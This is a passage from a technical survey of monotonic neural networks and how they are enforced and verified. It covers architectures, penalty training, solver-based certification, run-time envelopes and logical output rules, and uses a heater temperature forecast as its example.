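Sill proved that such networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function with bounded slopes as closely as desired on a box of inputs. In the proof, he lays a grid over the box and gives each grid point its own group of planes, arranged so that the network's value at any $x$ lies between the true function's values at the grid points just below and just above $x$. The true value lies between the same two numbers, so a finer grid lowers the limit on the error. With ten grid points per input and ten inputs, this construction would need ten billion groups. Real problems may need far fewer. Sill used at most 25 planes to predict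 the credit ratings of 196 bonds from ten financial ratios. The mean squared test error was 3.43, compared with 3.77 for the best ordinary network.

The hard maximum and minimum make training awkward because a single plane determines the output for each example. Training corrects only that plane, so some planes may never become useful. Runje and Shankaranarayana wrote that these networks are very difficult to train and not used in practice, but that assessment is out of date. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) credits Igel with a smooth version in 2024 that fixed this training problem. It replaces each maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is close to the maximum but depends on every plane, so every example corrects every plane to some extent. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026)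 derives the resulting gain, which is proportional to a weighted average of the planes' slopes and is positive because all those slopes are. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) smooths the same design with a different kind of average.

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) use a network related to Sill's to prove that a simulated system never reaches an unsafe state. They train a monotonic function that is low at the starting states and high at the unsafe ones, and whose value cannot cross a threshold between them as the system evolves. A monotonic function takes its largest value over a box at the box's top corner, so they only have to check corners. This let them certify a traffic model with 1,000 state variables. The proof requires the system itself to be monotonic, which they assume from prior knowledge such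 as physics.

A lattice is a look-up table that fills in values between its entries. With two inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, it stores an output for each corner of a square, $\theta_{00}, \theta_{10}, \theta_{01}$ and $\theta_{11}$, and blends them:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (1-x_1)(1-x_2)\,\theta_{00} + x_1(1-x_2)\,\theta_{10} + (1-x_1)x_2\,\theta_{01} + x_1x_2\,\theta_{11}$$

The gain from the first input is

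$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = (1-x_2)(\theta_{10} - \theta_{00}) + x_2(\theta_{11} - \theta_{01}),$$

so the function is monotonic in $x_1$ if $\theta_{10} \ge \theta_{00}$ and $\theta_{11} \ge \theta_{01}$. Two comparisons between stored numbers settle the matter for the whole square.

*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) stacks lattices into a deep network, with layers of non-negative weights and layers of calibrators between them. A calibrator is a piecewise-linear function that reshapes one input, and its stored values must not decrease. After each training step, the method moves the stored values to the nearest ones that satisfy all the monotonicity constraints.

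The main drawback is size, because a lattice with $S$ inputs stores $2^S$ values. A single lattice for a task with 49 inputs would need more than 500 trillion values. The version that scored best in validation instead used 30 lattices with five inputs each, so each lattice stored only 32 values. Seungil You and colleagues proved that their networks can approximate any monotonic function when the lattices blend their values in one particular way, but their experiments used the blend shown above, which the proof does not cover.

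### Activations that bend both ways

Runje and Shankaranarayana kept the non-negative weights and changed the activation. From ReLU they made two more curves:

$$\text{convex: } \max(0, z), \qquad \text{concave: } \min(0, z), \qquad \text{bounded: } \max(-1, \min(z, 1)).$$

The concave curve is ReLU turned upside down and back to front. None of the three ever falls, so the two-step proof applies without change. Each layer assigns some of its neurons to each curve. For inputs of zero or more, one convex neuron and one concave neuron reproduce the three points that defeated plain ReLU:

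$$f(x) = 1 + \max(0, x) + \min(0, x - 1), \qquad f(0) = 0,\; f(1) = 2,\; f(2) = 3.$$

The network needs no more weights than an ordinary one, and it can approximate any continuous monotonic function on a closed, bounded region. However, the designer must also decide how to divide the neurons among the curves. An engineer who knows that the heater's response is concave can use this choice to make the whole network concave as well as monotonic, by giving every neuron the concave curve.

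The approximation proof relied on the bounded curve. Sartor and colleagues showed that the other two are enough, using this combination:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \min(0,\, \alpha x - 0.5) + 1\bigr)$$

The function is 0 up to $x = -0.5/\alpha$, rises to 1 at $x = 0.5/\alpha$ and stays there. As $\alpha$ grows, the rise approaches a step. Using these steps, the construction needs four layers, regardless of the number of inputs. The first layer divides the input space with straight cuts, the next two combine the cuts into regions where the target exceeds a given level, and the last adds up the levels. The resulting network can fit any finite set of points that a monotonic function could pass through, provided that successive layers alternate between the convex curve and the concave one.

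A surprising consequence concerns the sign of the weights. Let $A$ and $B$ be tables of non-negative weights. If two successive layers use $-A$ and $-B$ with ReLU between them, then, leaving out the biases,

$$-B \max(0, -Ax) = B \min(0, Ax).$$

The right-hand side has non-negative weights and the concave curve. A network with four layers of non-positive weights and ordinary ReLU therefore alternates between the convex and concave curves, and can approximate any monotonic function. The same network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions.

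For practical use, Sartor and colleagues removed the restriction on the weights altogether. They split the weight table into its positive part $W^+$ and its negative part $W^-$, with zeros in the remaining places, and compute

$$\hat f(x) = \sigma(W^+x + b) - \sigma(W^-x + b).$$

When $x$ rises, the first term cannot fall. The quantity inside the second term cannot rise, so with the minus sign in front, the second term cannot fall either. The weights can take any values during training, and their signs determine which way each connection bends. Each layer needs a second matrix multiplication, which did not noticeably slow the tested networks.

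### Building the function from its slope

Another approach starts from the gain. A function whose slope is positive everywhere must rise, so Wehenkel and Louppe proposed in 2019 to let a network produce the slope and then integrate it:

$$f(p) = b + \int_0^p \varphi(g(t))\, dt, \qquad \varphi(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$$

Here $g$ is an ordinary network with no restrictions, and $\varphi$ turns any number into a positive one, so the slope of $f$ at $p$, $\varphi(g(p))$, is always positive. Since $g$ can take almost any shape, so can the slope, and $f$ can come close to any smooth increasing function of one input. The drawback is that a computer has to approximate the integral by evaluating $g$ at many points.

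Suau, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Preserving Networks*, apply the idea twice to control curvature as well. For a response that rises and is concave, like the heater's, their formula becomes

$$U(p) = b_0 + \int_0^p \varphi\!\left( b_1 - \int_0^t \varphi(g(s))\, ds \right) dt.$$

The inner integral grows with $t$, so the expression in brackets falls. This lowers the slope, but the slope stays positive. Each extra kilowatt therefore adds some warming, but never more than the previous one did. The engineer can also make the curve pass exactly through a known point, such as zero warming at zero power.

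When there are several inputs, Suau and colleagues add up one curve for each input and one surface for each pair of inputs. A surface can slope downwards and cancel the rise of a curve. To prevent this, they compute the surface on a grid, find the steepest fall at each step, and add enough to offset it. Using only pairs keeps the computation small, but the sum cannot represent an effect that depends on three inputs at once, such as their product. Suau and colleagues claim the guarantee only within the input range that the engineer sets in advance.

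A similar running total appears in the monotonic version of the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, a type of network that learns a separate curve for every connection where an ordinary one learns a single weight. Each curve is a spline, a smooth line made of short pieces whose heights depend on coefficients $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots$. If the coefficients increase, so does the curve. In *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ensure this by training unrestricted numbers $\omega_k$ and setting

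$$\gamma_1 = \omega_1, \qquad \gamma_k = \gamma_{k-1} + e^{\omega_k}.$$

Each step up in a learned curve is an exponential, so it is positive. The rest of each layer consists of positive weights and ReLU. Every choice of parameters therefore gives a monotonic network, whereas an earlier design, MonoKAN, had to correct its parameters during training to keep them within the permitted set. The engineer can also plot each learned curve to inspect it.

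Krasnov and colleagues also worked out how many extra features a network may need if all its features must be monotonic. The network they considered turns data into a list of features so that similar items end up close together. Any smooth feature is the sum of an increasing part and a decreasing part. Reversing the sign of the decreasing part gives two increasing features in place of one. If $k$ of the $N$ original features are not monotonic, $N + k$ monotonic features, at most twice the original number, can therefore keep the same groups of items apart.

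Their network had a median squared error of 0.05 on artificial monotonic functions of six inputs, compared with 0.02 for the smooth min-max network. The error of an unconstrained Kolmogorov-Arnold network was about 300,000 times that of the monotonic one. But that comparison included no ordinary network, so the gap may be due more to how easily unconstrained splines overfit than to the value of monotonicity in general.

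### Adding a steep enough line

Every design described so far restricts each piece of the network so that its output can only rise as its inputs rise. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (Kitouni, Nolte and Williams, 2021) instead lets the network's output rise or fall but limits how steeply, then adds a linear term steep enough to offset the steepest possible fall.

Let $g$ be a network whose output changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit change in any one input. This is a Lipschitz bound, and it means that every gain of $g$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. Let $I$ be the set of inputs in which the model should be monotonic, and define

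$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} x_i.$$

For each input in $I$, the added term contributes exactly $\lambda$ to the gain, so

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} + \lambda, \qquad 0 \le \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \le 2\lambda.$$

To enforce the bound on $g$, Kitouni and colleagues limit how strongly each input to a layer can affect the layer's outputs. For each input, they add up the absolute values of the weights that multiply it, and scale those weights down if the total exceeds $\lambda^{1/m}$, where $m$ is the number of layers. If the activation's slope never exceeds 1, changing one input by one unit then changes the outputs by a total of at most $\lambda^{1/m}$ after one layer, and at most $\lambda$ after all $m$ layers.

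The bound applies to each input separately. If $g$ instead had a limit based on straight-line distance, the squares of its gains would have to add up to at most $\lambda^2$. Then $f$ would still be monotonic, but $g$ could not have a gain of $-\lambda$ in two inputs at once, so $f$ could never be flat in both at the same time.

ReLU works poorly here because it discards part of its input. Under a Lipschitz bound of 1, a ReLU network cannot even reproduce the absolute value $|x|$. Kitouni and colleagues instead use GroupSort, an activation that sorts the numbers within small groups and passes all of them on.

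The engineer has to choose $\lambda$, and if it is too small, the network cannot fit the data well. The heater's rise of 3 degrees between 1 and 2 kW requires $2\lambda \ge 3$. With a modest $\lambda$, though, a single faulty reading cannot pull the curve sharply towards itself.

The construction can be adapted to enforce the two-sided gain bounds from the previous section. For a gain between $a$ and $b$, the engineer keeps the slope of $g$ within $\pm(b-a)/2$ and adds a line with slope $(a+b)/2$. For 0.5 to 3 degrees per kilowatt, the slope limit is $\pm 1.25$ and the added term is $1.75p$. If the model matches the 10 degrees measured at 4 kW, its forecast at 7 kW must then lie between 11.5 and 19 degrees. The Bounded Derivative Network, a design from process control, also limits gains on both sides.

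### Inputs that the rule does not cover

Few models should be monotonic in every input. For example, opening a vent warms a room in summer and cools it in winter. A partially monotonic network has to allow both effects while keeping the predicted temperature monotonic in heating.

Runje and Shankaranarayana label each input 1 if the output should rise as the input rises, $-1$ if the output should fall, and 0 if the input is unconstrained. In the first layer, weights are non-negative on inputs labelled 1, non-positive on inputs labelled $-1$, and of either sign on unconstrained inputs. All later layers have non-negative weights. When a constrained input changes, the first layer's outputs therefore move in the required direction, and the later layers preserve that direction.

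They can also pass through an entire unconstrained network first. Write $p$ for the constrained inputs and $s$ for the free ones:

$$f(p, s) = M\bigl(p,\, N(s)\bigr)$$

$N$ can be any network, including one that processes images, and $M$ is monotonic in $p$. The rule compares forecasts that share the same $s$, and therefore the same $N(s)$. In the integral design, both $g$ and the starting value $b$ can depend on free inputs. A lattice compares stored values only along the constrained directions. In the Lipschitz design, the engineer leaves free inputs out of the added sum, but their gains must still lie between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$.

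The guarantee fails if a free input depends on a constrained one. Suppose the free inputs include the building's total electricity use, which rises with the heater's power. Raising the heater's power then changes both inputs, and the forecast can fall even though the network is monotonic in the heater-power input. The engineer has to check every free input for such a dependence, including inputs computed from other measurements.

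Forecasts over several hours bring a related trap. A controller that needs to look two hours ahead can feed the one-hour forecast back in as the room's starting temperature. The effect of heating in the first hour on the temperature after the second is then a product of two gains:

$$\text{two-hour gain} = (\text{gain from starting temperature}) \times (\text{gain from heating})$$

If the engineer constrained only the heating, the other factor could be negative, in which case more heating now would lower the forecast for two hours ahead. Constraining the starting temperature as well prevents this. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, most research on monotonic networks deals with a fixed list of inputs, though a credit bureau holds a patent on monotonic recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next.

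### Far from the data

All these designs keep the sign rule wherever their guarantee applies, but they extrapolate very differently. The table describes what happens when a constrained input moves far beyond the data and the other inputs stay fixed.

| Design | Far above the data | Far below the data |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | Levels off | Levels off |
| Non-negative weights, ReLU | Straight line | Flat |
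| Min-max | Rising straight line | Falling straight line |
| Lattice | Flat beyond the chosen range | Flat beyond the chosen range |
| Mixed activations, or weights split by sign | Usually a straight line | Usually a straight line |
| Convex and concave layers in strict alternation | Flat | Flat |
| Integrated slope | Depends on $g$ | Depends on $g$ |
| Lipschitz with added line | Straight line, gain between 0 and $2\lambda$ | Straight line, gain between 0 and $2\lambda$ |

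A finite weighted sum of sigmoids has upper and lower limits, so its output levels off for extreme inputs. Lattices are flat outside a fixed input range because You et al. clip every input to that range before looking it up. A network made of ReLU pieces has a limited number of bends, so it continues in a straight line beyond the last one. In a min-max network, that line always rises because all the slopes are positive.

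Sartor and colleagues criticise bounded activations because they cannot continue a trend, which matters for forecasting over time and for predicting when machines will wear out. But the alternating network in their proof has the same weakness, because its concave layers cannot go above zero and its convex layers cannot go below zero, so the output is bounded in both directions. The version with weights split by sign avoids this because each layer can contain both convex and concave bends. Its output can keep rising or falling as long as training leaves a path of suitable weights from input to output.

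A flat forecast satisfies the sign rule, but it can mislead a controller. If the model predicts the same 10 degrees at every power from 4 kW up, a controller that is also designed to save energy would never go above 4 kW, however cold the room. The engineer can prevent this by adding a term such as $0.5p$ to any monotonic network, which guarantees that the forecast rises by at least half a degree per kilowatt everywhere.

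Extending a model's slope beyond the data can produce a larger error than keeping it flat if the real response bends. For example, if the log from the van de Vusse reactor ends at a flow of 60 tank volumes per hour, before the concentration peaks, a model that stays flat beyond the log is too high by 0.19 mol/l at a flow of 200. This is the smallest error possible for a model that fits the log and satisfies the sign rule. A model that continues the average slope between 40 and 60 is too high by 0.78 mol/l.

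With an integrated slope, the forecast's direction is guaranteed, but there is no limit on how fast it changes. Outside the training data, that rate depends on what the unconstrained network $g$ does. If $g$ keeps falling, the slope shrinks towards zero and the forecast levels off. If $g$ keeps rising, the slope rises too, and the forecast climbs faster and faster.

Splines can also stop being monotonic outside their grid. Krasnov and colleagues define their network for inputs between $-1$ and $1$. The standard building blocks of a spline fall to zero beyond the grid, so a curve that was positive at the edge would fall to zero too. An engineer who expects larger inputs has to widen the grid, clip the inputs or extend the curve in a way that keeps it rising.

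### Choosing a design

Test scores are only a weak guide for choosing among these designs. In Sartor and colleagues' comparison, seven monotonic network designs predicted loan defaults with accuracies between 64.9% and 65.4%. The gaps were wider for the fuel economy of cars, where the mean squared error was 7.34 for weights split by sign, 7.58 for the Lipschitz design of *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023), 8.37 for mixed activations, 10.14 for min-max and 13.34 for lattices. The min-max network was the original hard version, not the smoothed one. Sartor and colleagues were also testing their own method, and none of these scores measures how the networks perform beyond the training range.

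It makes more sense to choose a design based on what the engineer knows. If the engineer knows both the lowest and highest plausible gain, the Lipschitz design can use them, and its forecasts cannot change faster than the highest gain allows. If the curvature is known, a shape-preserving network suits a handful of inputs that interact at most in pairs, and an all-concave or all-convex network suits a larger number of inputs.

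When only the direction of an input's effect is known, weights split by sign are a sensible default, because they train like an ordinary network and require no decision about activations. Smooth min-max networks are a good alternative where the forecast must keep rising beyond the data. Lattices and monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold networks suit inputs with firm limits, such as a valve that opens from 0% to 100%, and an expert can inspect the curves they learn. Plain ReLU with non-negative weights is worth using only if the response is convex.

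Whichever design the engineer picks, they can plot the forecast in a few minutes, out to the most extreme input the controller could request. The expert who supplied the sign rule can then judge whether the curve should level off there, keep climbing or turn around.

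## Training with penalties and verifying the result

An engineer who already has a working network, or who needs a type with no monotonic version, can leave the architecture alone and change the training loss instead. In *Monotonicity Hints* (1996), Sill and Abu-Mostafa used the word "hint" for any information about the target function beyond the examples. To turn a sign rule into a hint, they drew an input $x$, raised one of its entries by a random amount to get $x'$, and compared the network's two outputs:

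$$E = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y(x') \ge y(x) \\ \left(y(x) - y(x')\right)^2 & \text{if } y(x') < y(x) \end{cases}$$

They averaged $E$ over many such pairs, multiplied the average by a weight $\lambda$ of 5,000, and added the result to the loss. They picked the value of $\lambda$ "somewhat arbitrarily".

On 666 credit card applications, with 500 pairs for each of six inputs, the hints cut the share of wrong test predictions from 24.6% to 21.8%. Early stopping, a standard remedy for overfitting, cut it to 23.4%. On new pairs, the average violation shrank about 250-fold but did not reach zero. Because the data's owners kept the meaning of the inputs confidential, Sill and Abu-Mostafa used a linear model fitted to the training data to decide whether each input should raise or lower the output. The improvement therefore came from making the network simpler, without expert knowledge of those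 directions.

### The loss at three points

Training software can compute the gain at any point directly, so many later methods penalise negative gains instead of reversed pairs. For the heater forecast $h$ and its power input $p$, with $n$ sample points, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \text{data error} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\; -\frac{\partial h}{\partial p}(x_k)\right).$$

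Suppose the data error is 0.5 and the gains at three sample points are 2, −0.3 and −0.6 degrees per kilowatt. The violations are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.3. The positive gain does not offset the two negative ones. With $\lambda = 10$, the loss is $0.5 + 10 \times 0.3 = 3.5$.

Now suppose training could remove both violations, but only by letting the data error rise to 0.9. With $\lambda = 10$, removing them lowers the loss from 3.5 to 0.9, so training favors the change. With $\lambda = 1$, removing them would raise the loss from 0.8 to 0.9, so the violations stay.

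Many methods square each violation, which makes the loss smoother but weakens the penalty on small violations. Suppose letting the gain at a point fall to $-v$ lowers the data error by $cv$. With penalty weight $\lambda$, the plain penalty changes the loss by $(\lambda - c)v$, so the best choice is $v = 0$ once $\lambda$ exceeds $c$. The squared penalty changes it by $\lambda v^2 - cv$, which is smallest at $v = c/(2\lambda)$. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks that violation but never removes it. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) likewise notes that a squared penalty does not guarantee the rule even for the pairs used in training.

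### Choosing the weight

The usual way to choose $\lambda$ is to train with several values and compare the results, but this comparison can mislead. In *DIM*, Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025) predicted ride-hailing trips between districts of Chicago, using penalty weights from 0 to 1. For one small network and one rule, the squared test error was 14.4 with no penalty, 12.3 with a weight of 0.2 and 21.0 with a weight of 0.4. These differences look more like chance variation between training runs than an effect of the penalty. For each rule, they then report the best result from five non-zero weights, and the best of five noisy results will often beat a single baseline even if the penalty has no effect.

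Their penalty also compares the network's predictions with a fitted straight line instead of checking whether they keep rising. It penalises any step that rises less than the line does. The heater's measured rises of 4, 7, 9 and 10 degrees have a best-fitting slope of 2 degrees per kilowatt, so the last step, a rise of 1 degree, would count as a violation. Salim and colleagues acknowledge that the straight line could introduce bias where the true response is curved.

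Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements. A fixed weight trades off accuracy against the requirement, and the engineer learns how well the model complies only after a full training run. Lowering the weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. They mainly criticize losses that include the constrained quantity itself. For the heater, such a loss would add $\lambda$ times the negative of the gain, which would keep favoring steeper responses long after the rule was satisfied. They exempt penalties that apply only to violations, such as the one above, but an engineer using those still has to find a large enough weight.

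Their suggested alternative is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that adapts during training. After each step, the computer updates it by

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{average violation} - \varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the violation the engineer will tolerate and $\eta$ is a step size. With an average violation of 0.3, a tolerance of 0.01 and a step size of 10, the weight grows by 2.9. When the violation drops below 0.01, the weight starts to shrink and training can concentrate on the data again. A tolerance of zero would make the weight a ratchet, because an average violation is never negative.

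Ramirez and colleagues tested the idea on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The adaptive method, using the same 20 numbers as step sizes, hit the target 15 times, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They concede that a finer search might have found a good fixed weight, but each extra value requires another training run. The adaptive method added about 5% to the training time in this test and under 2% in another.

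Adaptive weights can oscillate, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that they don't ensure compliance on new data either.

### Between and beyond the sample points

A penalty acts only at its sample points, so the engineer has to decide where to put them. Sill and Abu-Mostafa drew theirs from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the training inputs, including the correlations between them. For the winter heater log, that method would almost never produce a hot day with the heater at full power. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) drew 1,024 new points at every training step, spread evenly over the range of permitted inputs. That works for a few inputs but covers the space too thinly when there are hundreds, so for a data set with 276 inputs, Liu, Han and colleagues first had the network compress the unconstrained ones to ten numbers.

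A network can have no penalty at all and still break the rule between the points. Take the forecast

$$h(p) = 0.5p + 0.25\sin(2\pi p), \qquad \frac{dh}{dp} = 0.5 + 1.57\cos(2\pi p).$$

The gain is 2.07 at every whole number of kilowatts, so a penalty evaluated only at those points is zero. The gain is −1.07 halfway between them, and the forecast falls over about 40% of the range. Fresh random points would soon reveal this violation, but narrower dips are harder to find. If a violation occupies a millionth of the sampled input region, 1,024 new random points per training step will hit it about once in a thousand steps. The penalty has no direct influence outside the sampled region.

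A network can also reduce the penalty to zero by ignoring the heater, since a flat response satisfies the sign rule. In the winter log, the outdoor temperature supplies much of the same information as the heater's power, so ignoring the heater might barely change the training or test error. But in July the model would predict that the heater has no effect. If the engineer knows a minimum gain, such as 0.5, replacing the penalty with $\max(0,\, 0.5 - \text{gain})$ penalizes a flat response too.

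*Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Entropy Prediction in Heterogeneous Systems* (Sahoo and Patra, 2026) compares a penalty with a structural constraint in a simulation of a cooled stirred tank, where one chemical turns into another and gives off heat. The network predicted the concentration, the temperature and the rate of entropy production, which cannot be negative under the second law of thermodynamics. A version trained with a penalty of weight 10 predicted a negative rate at 23 of 1,000 test times. These violations clustered near the start, when conditions in the tank were changing quickly. The version with the structural constraint passed its raw output $z$ through $\ln(1 + e^z)$, which is positive for every $z$, and had no violations.

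The zero follows from the formula and would hold under any conditions. The 23 is less informative, because Sahoo and Patra report only one penalty weight, and a larger one might have left fewer violations. The test times came from the same simulated 500 seconds as the training times, so the penalised network broke the rule even within its training distribution. But keeping one output positive is far easier than keeping a function monotonic, so the result is weak evidence of how the two approaches compare on sign rules.

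### Raising the penalty until a proof succeeds

Liu and colleagues kept the penalty and added a proof that the trained network satisfies the constraint. Their method trains a network with penalty weight $\lambda = 1$, computes the smallest gain anywhere in the permitted region, and stops if that gain is not negative. Otherwise it multiplies $\lambda$ by ten and trains again.

The proof relies on a property of ReLU networks. With one hidden layer, the network is

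$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

and each neuron is either on, passing its input through, or off. Let $z_i$ be 1 if neuron $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The gain from input $j$ is then $\sum_i a_i w_{ij} z_i$, a sum over the neurons that are on. To find its minimum, a solver searches over inputs $x$ and switches $z_i$ together, subject to

$$w_i \cdot x + b_i \le u_i z_i, \qquad w_i \cdot x + b_i \ge l_i (1 - z_i),$$

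where $u_i$ and $l_i$ are upper and lower limits on the neuron's input in the region. If $z_i$ is 0, the first condition forces the neuron's input to be zero or less. If $z_i$ is 1, the second forces it to be zero or more. This is a mixed-integer linear program: every formula is linear, but some of the variables must be whole numbers.

These conditions matter because many combinations of switches cannot occur. Consider

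$$f(p) = 3\max(0, p) - \max(0, p-2) - \max(0, p-4)$$

for powers from 1 to 7 kW. If the first neuron could be off while the other two were on, the gain would be −2. But any power above 4 kW also turns the first neuron on, so the true gains are 3, then 2, then 1. The solver rules out the impossible combination and proves that the function is monotonic, even though two of its three terms pull downwards. If the last term were three times as large, the gain above 4 kW would be −1, and the solver would return a power in that range as a counterexample.

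The solver can stop as soon as it has shown that the gain cannot go below zero, without finding the exact minimum. Liu and colleagues found that their squared penalty always left the smallest gain slightly negative, consistent with the $c/(2\lambda)$ calculation, so they adjusted the formula with a small constant.

Deeper networks are harder to verify because the gain becomes a sum of products of switches. A network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each has 8,000 such products. Liu and colleagues therefore split a deep network into pairs of layers and proved each pair monotonic separately. This is sufficient because a chain of monotonic functions is monotonic, but it rejects networks in which one pair violates monotonicity and another cancels the violation. The researchers applied the penalty to each pair during training to make the proofs succeed.

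On a 48-core computer in 2020, checking a pair of layers whose first layer had 100 neurons took less than 4 seconds. Liu and colleagues considered exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 switches. In one certified network, 42,972 of 100,000 paths from the constrained inputs to the output had a negative product of weights, so inspecting the signs of the weights could not have proved the network monotonic.

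The certified networks were slightly more accurate than the structural designs. On criminal reoffending, the certified network was right for 68.8% of test cases, against 67.9% for a deep lattice network and 67.3% for a network with non-negative weights. On loan defaults, it beat both by 0.1 points. On chest X-rays, it scored 66.3% and the lattice network 65.4%, but only the certified network had its image-processing part retrained. Without that retraining, it scored 62.3%, the lowest of all the methods. These tests show that a network can be certified without losing much accuracy on familiar data, but none of them included a shift in conditions.

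### Correcting the forecast at run time

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, guaranteed monotonicity without requiring the network itself to be monotonic. Their tool, COMET, corrects each prediction when a user asks for it. One version, the upper envelope, replaces the forecast at $x$ with the highest forecast at any input that is no greater than $x$ in the constrained entries and identical in the others:

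$$f^u(x) = \max_{x' \le x} f(x')$$

Raising a constrained input adds candidates to this search and removes none, so the maximum cannot fall. The lower envelope takes the minimum over inputs no smaller than $x$. If a network forecasts temperature rises of 4, 7, 6 and 10 degrees at 1, 2, 3 and 4 kW, and we consider only those four powers, the upper envelope gives 4, 7, 7 and 10, and the lower gives 4, 6, 6 and 10.

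The choice of envelope can matter a lot. If the forecasts at increasing powers were 4, 20, 9 and 10, the upper envelope would carry the mistaken 20 on to every higher power, while the lower envelope would give 4, 9, 9 and 10. A mistaken dip would drag down the lower envelope at every smaller power. Sivaraman and colleagues used whichever envelope fitted the training data better, but this choice offers little protection if the mistake lies outside the training data.

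COMET finds the maximum with a solver that handles logical conditions and linear inequalities together. The user's input fixes every unconstrained entry, so the solver searches only over the constrained ones. This took a few seconds per prediction for a network with three layers of 12 neurons that predicts cars' fuel economy, and larger networks took longer. Searching the whole input space for the worst violating pair took 48 minutes for a single rule. A few seconds per prediction is acceptable for a loan decision, but not for a controller that compares thousands of heating plans before each action.

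The second part of COMET uses counterexamples in training. For each training point, the solver finds the inputs that most violate the rule. In regression tasks, COMET labels the training point and its counterexamples with the average of the network's predictions for them. In classification tasks, the counterexamples take the training point's label. COMET then trains the network again on the enlarged data. This retraining reduced the number of counterexamples on test data by 62% on average. It removed all 84 in one income-prediction task. In a heart disease task with two rules, it only reduced the average from about 60 to 40, so a guarantee still requires the envelope.

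| House prices, rule that more crime never raises the price | Mean squared test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 14.37 |
| Ordinary network with envelope | 14.02 |
| COMET: retrained, with envelope | 11.07 |
| Deep lattice network | 12.06 |
| Min-max network | 25.89 |

The differences at the top of this table are small compared with the variation between data splits, which was about 3 for COMET. Better compliance also did not always improve accuracy. When Sivaraman and colleagues selected the retrained network with the fewest counterexamples, its envelope had a higher error than the original network's envelope.

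### What verifiers can check now

The sizes and times from 2020 are out of date. Each year, developers of verification tools compete on a common set of networks and properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems, with networks of up to 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to compute limits on each layer's output and splits the problem into smaller cases wherever those limits are too loose. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant.

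Monotonicity is harder to verify than the size of the largest verified networks suggests. Verifying an image classifier typically means checking whether small changes to one image can alter its label, whereas a monotonicity constraint has to hold across the whole input region. Liu and colleagues identified this difference as the main difficulty.

The 2026 competition included a benchmark for monotonicity, with 50 problems on 31 networks and a time limit of about 100 seconds per problem. Its name refers to ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Stating a sign rule requires referring to the same network twice, which the competition's earlier format did not allow. In the new format, the engineer can ask the verifier for two inputs that differ only in heater power, where the higher power gives the lower forecast. If the verifier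 proves that no such pair exists, the network is monotonic in heater power over the input region checked.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) explains why general-purpose tools can check monotonicity. For ReLU networks, this problem is co-NP-complete, as is checking that outputs stay within a given range, and a checker for one can decide the other without modification. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule out all violations for every network. A verifier may therefore fail on some small networks even if it succeeds on much larger ones.

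Many verifiers analyze a network as if it used exact numbers, but computers round numbers when they run it. Ladner and colleagues warn that results extremely close to a property's boundary can therefore depend on the software that runs the network. An engineer can allow for this by requiring a proof that the gain stays above a small positive number.

The heater forecast has three inputs and needs far fewer parameters than the collision-avoidance networks, so it is now reasonable to try a verifier on it after any penalised training, over the full range of −15 to 40 °C and 0 to 7 kW. If the verifier runs out of time, the engineer still has no guarantee, and using a network that is monotonic by construction is the simpler way to get one.

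## Enforcing rules on a network's outputs

A rule about a single forecast, unlike a sign rule, does not require comparing forecasts. Engineers can add it to the training loss, enforce it at the output layer, or do both.

### Turning a logical rule into a loss

A network given a picture of a traffic light might output a probability of 0.7 that the red light is on and 0.6 that the green light is on. The rule is that the two lights are never on together. Ordinary logic has only true and false, so it can't measure how badly these probabilities break the rule. Training needs a loss that changes smoothly with both probabilities.

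Fuzzy logic provides one by letting a statement be partly true, with a truth value between 0 and 1. If a statement has truth $a$, its negation has truth $1 - a$. For "A and B" there are several formulas, which agree when both values are 0 or 1 and differ in between:

| Formula for "A and B" | Truth of "red and green" | Truth of "not both" |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller of $a$ and $b$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
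| $a \times b$ | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| $\max(0,\, a + b - 1)$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |

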